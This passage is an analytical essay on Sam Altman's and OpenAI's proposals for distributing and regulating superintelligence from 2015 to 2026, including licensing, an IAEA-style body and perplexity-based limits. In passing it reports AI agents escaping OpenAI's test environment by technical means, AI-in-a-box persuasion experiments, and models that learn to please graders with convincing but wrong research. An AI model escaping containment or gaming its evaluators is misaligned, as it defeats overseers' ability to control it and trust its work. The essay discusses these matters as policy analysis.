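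Three days later Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the board of its non-profit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He therefore expected the risk to grow, to about 6% a year in the second and third years. He stressed that these figures were personal beliefs and did not come from a precise model. Even so, one of OpenAI's own overseers thought the industry was far from a robust guarantee.

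### Cheap, widely available and not concentrated

Altman's second step, distributing superintelligence, is an idea much older than the essay. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, Altman defended this as a safety measure. He argued that most people are good and together restrain the few who are not, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. He then expected OpenAI to make its work open source, so that anyone could use it.

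By 2025 Altman was talking mainly about access to a service. In *The Gentle Singularity* he said that distributing superintelligence widely was critically important "given the economic implications". In *Abundant Intelligence*, published that September, he suggested that access to AI might eventually become a fundamental human right. He imagined that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough either to cure cancer or to give every student on earth a personal tutor. He argued for building more computing capacity because nobody would want to choose between the two.

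More computing power would help make AI cheap. Altman had estimated earlier that year that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. But cheap and widely available AI can still leave power concentrated. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and one company can change it or switch it off. OpenAI has released two models whose weights anyone can download, but Wheatley notes that its most powerful ones remain closed. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the power lines that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. Households got light from those lines but did not control the power stations.

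The second step also depends on Altman's claim that society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". He cites the industrial revolution, after which people found new jobs. Mowshowitz asked why this should still hold when the smartest minds and most capable agents are AIs. In the past, people adapted by using new tools to do things the tools could not do alone, but there might be few things a superintelligence could not do alone.

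Mowshowitz also saw a contradiction between the steps. If every AI pursues what people collectively want, it must sometimes refuse what its own user wants. Altman can partly answer this with his broad bounds, since laws already leave people free within limits. But tighter bounds leave users with less power, and Altman did not say who would set them or how tight they should be.

### Is it safer to share?

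Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, criticized the founding argument in his 2015 essay. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Good's best hope is a head start, but publishing each discovery lets Dr. Amoral download it and skip the testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace. Alexander also thought people who worried about who will "use" a superintelligence were assuming too much, because nobody yet knew how to make one usable.

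Wide access can make a catastrophe likely even when each user is very unlikely to cause one. Suppose a million people each have a powerful system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody else can stop. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Altman's argument depends on somebody being able to stop the harm. That is plausible for fraud or hacking, where defenders can use the same AI as attackers, but less so for an engineered virus, which may spread before anyone has a vaccine. Alexander's objection is also weaker against what OpenAI does now than against what it planned in 2015, because a company can monitor a service and withdraw it.

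Altman replies that restricting AI is dangerous too. In an August 2026 interview, he said that some people are so nervous about losing control of AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley reports that Altman worries this fear could hand control to a few companies or people. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) similarly argues against reserving advanced AI for "the blessed few", but accepts that safety requires some restrictions.

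Restriction does carry a risk, because a small group with sole control of a superintelligence might never have to give it up. But Alexander had considered that risk in 2015 and thought it much less serious than the likely destruction of the human race. To answer him, Altman needs to show that sharing superintelligence doesn't make extinction more likely, and pointing to the danger of tyranny isn't enough. His argument is much stronger if alignment is already solved, because the main remaining question is then who gives the orders.

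### The meaning of "then"

The order of the steps therefore matters a lot. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, made this point in 2023 when he commented on a draft of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He supported sharing the benefits of AGI, but he expected early AGIs to be capable of overpowering the rest of the world, and thought giving everyone access to them would be like putting a nuclear bomb in every household. He considered wide access critical once the most dangerous period was over. Taken literally, Altman's 2025 plan is mostly consistent with his view, since it puts distribution after alignment.

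Yet OpenAI distributes stronger systems every year while alignment remains unsolved. This is consistent with the plan if the second step, distribution, applies only to superintelligence. Today's models are not superintelligent, and OpenAI releases them partly to learn how to align later ones.

Altman's curve has no clear point at which AI becomes superintelligent. If AI improves smoothly, each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, and a company can always say that the latest one is not yet superintelligent. Altman blurs the line further by writing that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who had ever lived. If that kind of power calls for a guarantee of alignment, OpenAI began distributing it long before solving alignment. Like iterative deployment, the plan needs a stopping point set in advance, and the essay doesn't give one.

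### Revisions in 2026

In April 2026, after the attack on his home, Altman returned to the political reason for sharing AI. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things. The only solution he could think of was to share the technology broadly "and for no one to have the ring", as quoted by The Decoder. He wanted individuals to have more power and the democratic system to stay in control. OpenAI should be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power", according to PC Gamer's *It has a real ring of power dynamic to it*. In Tolkien's novel, the heroes destroy the ring because it corrupts whoever holds it, so the comparison fits a ban on superintelligence at least as well as wide distribution.

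In the same post, Altman called for a "society-wide response" to the threats from AI, including policies for a difficult economic transition. In his 2025 plan, he had mostly taken society's resilience for granted, but he now treated it as something people would have to build.

Sixteen days later, in *Our principles*, Altman wrote that OpenAI might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He also wrote that the company should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence comes in. This is the clearest admission in his posts that the two steps can conflict. It is also in tension with his complaint in August about people who would trade liberty for safety. The two remarks are compatible, since he accepted giving up "some" and objected to giving up "a lot", but he hasn't explained how to decide how much is too much.

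In June, Altman and Pachocki made distribution part of safety again, writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", because more of the world could then help to build resilience. They set OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on earth a personal AGI. They also explained how they hoped to solve alignment, which Altman had not explained in 2025. OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher, and by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They thought sufficient progress on alignment would need AI to test ideas and find mistakes.

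The idea is attractive because alignment is a hard research problem and AI is now good at research. But people would have to judge whether the results were right. A model that has learned to please its grader may produce alignment research that looks convincing and is wrong, and Højmark and colleagues' findings make that a practical worry. A false mathematical proof is fairly easy to catch because a computer can check each step, but no such check exists for the claim that a model will behave well in a situation it has never encountered.

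An automated researcher would also speed up the work that makes AI more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment needs ten more years of research and superintelligence needs five. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, superintelligence still arrives first, in six months, and alignment is solved in a year. People also have far less time to notice and react. The plan works only if AI speeds up alignment research much more than capabilities research, or if developers deliberately hold capabilities back.

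Pachocki accepted most of this in September. He warned that alignment might not advance sufficiently faster than general intelligence, and recommended directing automated research towards safety and coordinating to slow development when needed. In June, he and Altman had already allowed for such slowdowns. By the end of November, OpenAI was describing human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people.

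## Rules and limits on AI development, from 2015 to 2026

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, written in 2015 before he had an AI company, Altman called on the US government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He thought governments often over-regulated technology, but he supported regulation where humanity's survival was in question. As a precedent for strong measures, he cited SILEX, a laser-based uranium enrichment method that a private company developed and the US government classified.

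Altman wanted a new agency to regulate AI development, because he believed the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. He also thanked several people for reading his drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Amodei published his own proposals on the same day as Altman's latest.

### The five proposals of 2015

Altman warned that people might deliberately misuse machine intelligence, for instance to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, and that somebody might build a superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) that behaved unpredictably.

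Altman first proposed that governments look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a significant machine intelligence or already getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but could keep their methods secret. This would protect trade secrets but somewhat reduce safety, since a regulator who sees only demonstrations has to trust that the company is showing its most capable system and knows what that system can do.

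His second proposal was to require safeguards during development. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", regulators could confine the work to computers with no network connection, require a person to approve each round of self-improvement, and have outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these measures would work against anything but accidental errors, because humans "will always be the weak link". He cited the AI-in-a-box experiments, in which someone playing a confined AI tries to talk a guard into releasing it. He still thought the safeguards were worth trying.

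Altman was right to doubt the isolation, though OpenAI's experience suggests a different weak point. The agents that got out of its test environment in July 2026 did so by technical means and did not need to persuade anybody. Human approval of self-improvement has meanwhile become less of a fixed requirement. In 2015 Altman suggested that the law should guarantee people a place in the process. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, sets a goal of finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop" as the company automates its research.

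The third proposal was operating rules for the first SMI. The SMI must not harm humanity directly or indirectly. It should detect other SMIs under development but take no action against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman compared the ban on harm to the "zeroth law" of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, but Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction. Altman was wise to leave that part out, because a machine with a duty to prevent all harm would have a reason to take control. His own rules are too restrictive, because an SMI that obeyed them could do almost nothing useful except watch for other SMIs. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement the rules.

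Altman's fourth proposal was generous research funding for groups that complied, especially those working on safety. The last, which he thought could wait, was a long-term framework for a safe and happy future alongside SMI, ideally through the merge.

Altman expected the rules to work largely through developers' need for funding. He thought a well-funded group of very smart people was more likely to build SMI than "a lone wolf in a garage", and most investors and large companies do not want to break major laws. His forecast of who would lead the field was good, but the funding argument does not apply to governments, which do not need venture capital. He also expected governments to outspend any private company once they took SMI seriously, in which case the same government might both regulate and develop it.

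Some people feared that regulation would slow the United States down and let another country develop the technology first. Altman replied that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome American companies' huge head start and density of talent. He also wanted every government to pass similar rules. His argument holds only while the lead is large and the rules are light, and a requirement to work on disconnected computers and stop for approval at every step is fairly heavy.

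### Licences and inspectors in 2023

Altman raised the idea of a new agency on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, Altman said he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", and audits by independent experts. In his written testimony, he suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold.

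Six days later Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, extended the plan to the whole world in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit the yearly growth of frontier capability.

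They also expected that the world would eventually need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. This authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or resources, such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed a system. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. The authority would deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

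The comparison with nuclear inspection is most useful for computing power. Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can look for both, much as they look for enrichment plants. But a finished model, unlike uranium, is a file that anyone with access can copy. A threshold set in computing power also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, after five years a developer could reach that capability with a thirty-second of the original amount, well below the threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or measure capability directly.

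The three men did not propose stopping the development of superintelligence, which they wrote would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits are enormous, the cost falls every year and more and more groups are trying. They said it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. But their proposal to cap the growth of AI also needs a good deal of surveillance, since inspectors would have to know who is training what. If inspectors could enforce a cap, they could probably enforce a pause. The better argument for a cap over a pause is that developers have less reason to cheat when they can still make progress and earn money.

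### The change of 2025

By July 2024 Altman was writing more about rivalry between countries. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) describes a Washington Post article in which Altman set out what governments and companies should do so that "democratic AI" would prevail over "authoritarian AI". The article still mentioned an international body like the IAEA, but as one of several possible models.

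On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to America's chances in the AI race to follow the European Union and create a heavy-handed process of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He said that some guardrails were necessary, but that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He favoured a light-touch federal framework over fifty different sets of state rules.

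Altman's positions at the two hearings are not fully consistent. His written testimony in 2023 suggested licensing the release of powerful models as well as their development, which would mean developers needed approval before release. The difference can be partly reconciled, because Cruz's question was loaded and a person can support licences while opposing a heavy-handed version of them. Licensing a developer also differs from requiring government approval of each product.

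Altman's estimate of the American lead may explain part of the change. In 2015 he called it huge. In 2025 he told the senators that it was hard to say how far ahead the country was, but "not a huge amount of time". If he believed that, he could no longer cite a huge lead to reassure people who feared that regulation would hand the lead to somebody else. He could have answered them by proposing an international agreement, as he had in 2023, but at this hearing he emphasized speed.

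### Slowing down together in 2026

In June 2026, Altman returned to the idea of an international body in *Built for broad benefit*, written with Pachocki. They wrote that there should ultimately be an organisation to help coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals should be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety, alignment and societal resilience could keep up. They argued that commercial and national competition are hard for anyone to escape alone.

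The June proposal goes a little further than the 2023 plan. A cap on yearly growth is set in advance, whereas the body proposed in June could respond to events, such as an accident. But Altman and Pachocki did not explain who would decide that a slowdown was needed, or what the body could do about a country that refused. The IAEA cannot close a reactor by itself. It reports violations to its members and to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

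Constantin reports that Altman addressed the Security Council in September and asked countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. That month OpenAI called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. The company wanted the United States to lead. Other countries might find American leadership hard to accept in a body with the power to slow them down.

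### The limits proposed in November

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman set out two principles. There should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. OpenAI argues in the post that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. The limits are meant to let that competition continue on common terms.

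A limit on how fast AI advances would not, alone, stop it from eventually reaching any level of intelligence, while a limit on intelligence can stop progress completely, but only until somebody raises it. Amodei's post of the same day was mainly about speed. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes his promise that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Reece concluded that Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it should be. OpenAI's 2023 proposal was closer to Amodei's on this point because it included a yearly cap on growth.

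To tell when a model is approaching a threshold, Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. They called it "our closest approximation of model IQ", according to Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Pachocki had suggested it as a shared measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, then for a passage of N words

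perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it tends to fall steadily as developers train larger models on more data. But Faisal notes that Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason in writing before it answers, and that it is hard to compare between companies. Comparison is hard partly because developers divide text into units of different lengths. Two models that each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2^100 have predicted it equally well, but if one divides the passage into 50 units and the other into 25, their perplexities are 4 and 16. Companies could solve this by agreeing to measure per character. They would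 also need to agree on a test text, and Faisal points out that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

A bigger difficulty is that the limit is supposed to be relative to people, and perplexity is a poor way to compare people with machines. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues gave people the same prediction task and found that even fairly small language models beat them. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it was still much worse than them at most kinds of work. Perplexity can show that one model is a step beyond another, but somebody would still have to decide how far above people that step is.

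The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still keep track of what a model is doing as it becomes more capable. The limits could then loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment increased and as human abilities grew. This could create a loophole if human abilities include what people can do with AI's help. Suppose the limit is twice human ability, and people working with an AI reach three-quarters of its level. Unaided people score 1, so the limit is 2. With an AI at that limit, they score 1.5, and the limit rises to 3. With an AI at the new limit, they score 2.25, and it rises to 4.5. The limit goes up by half each time, even if nobody has learned anything new about safety.

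Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey, or what would happen if one did not. Faisal adds that it has no timetable and does not mention government involvement, whereas Amodei published detailed proposals for legislation that day. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should ultimately surpass human intelligence, but did not suggest how. They may have intended some of these gaps to be filled by the standards and international body that OpenAI had already proposed that year. However, the November post asks developers for a commitment, which is weaker than a law.

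| Date | What the rules would cover | What would trigger them | Who would enforce them | Could they stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Development of SMI, and the behaviour of the first one | An unspecified "checkpoint" | A new US agency, with similar rules in other countries | They could hold a project at each self-improvement step until a person approved |
| May 2023 | Development and release of the most capable models | A threshold of capability or computing power | A US licensing agency, and eventually an international inspectorate | They could cap growth or withdraw a licence; OpenAI thought a worldwide stop risky and hard to enforce |
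| May 2025 | AI in general, through light federal rules | None specified | The US federal government | No; Altman opposed prior approval |
| June 2026 | Frontier development worldwide | A need for safety and resilience to catch up | An international organisation | They could slow it "when needed" |
| November 2026 | How capable superintelligence becomes relative to people | Successive thresholds, the first based on monitorability | Not specified | Yes, until developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards |

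### The charge of self-serving regulation

Critics have often accused Altman of asking for rules that would not affect what OpenAI sells, and the 2023 proposals support that criticism. Altman told the Senate that licensing was not meant for what models could do at the time, and OpenAI wrote that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. Burdensome mechanisms such as licences and audits would apply only above a significant capability threshold, which would have exempted ChatGPT. Public discussion, meanwhile, moved to systems that did not yet exist.

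OpenAI's lobbying made the charge more plausible. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that the company had privately argued to European officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans and the means to shut a model down. The company argued that the federal government should make such rules. The bill's threshold was high, so OpenAI could not object that it burdened small developers or harmless products. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and in May 2025 Altman asked Congress for light regulation.

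In Altman's defence, he proposed regulation in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent the idea to protect its products. A threshold also makes sense on safety grounds, because the dangers he wanted the agency to prevent come from very capable systems. "Governance of superintelligence" (2023) warned that applying similar standards to weaker technology would distract from those systems. The exemption also protected smaller companies and open-source projects. If OpenAI had wanted rules to keep competitors out, it would have done better to ask for a licence that every developer needed. Licences required only above a high threshold burden the leading companies first, though they can still protect those companies from a rival that is about to catch up.

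That is a fair answer to the claim that Altman never meant what he said about regulation, but it does not explain why OpenAI opposed a bill aimed at roughly the kind of developer he had wanted to license. Preferring federal rules is a respectable reason, since fifty different state laws would be a nuisance and Altman had asked for a national agency from the start. It would be more convincing if he had pressed for a strong federal law in 2025, when he had the chance.

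Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the November post's principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way" of saying that there are no limits. Landymore sarcastically suggested that Altman could do something about the pace of AI himself, since he runs one of the biggest companies building it.

Landymore's point is the easier one to answer. A company that stops alone may fall behind rivals that carry on, and OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to Israel National News, the company also said that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Common rules would solve this problem, but only if each developer could see that the others were obeying. The proposal's lack of an inspector is therefore a serious gap, because it would leave a careful company in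 the same position as before.

Downes is right that a limit anyone can raise at will restricts little. But a fixed limit would be hard to defend if safety methods improved, just as engineers routinely allow heavier loads on a bridge once they have tested it. The limit's value depends on whether the developer has to convince anyone else before raising it. The post requires a demonstration of safeguards, which could be a strict condition if outsiders judged it, and its first test, monitorability, is fairly demanding. Two months earlier, Pachocki had warned that OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models was becoming less reliable, so an independent inspector might well have refused to approve OpenAI's own next model.
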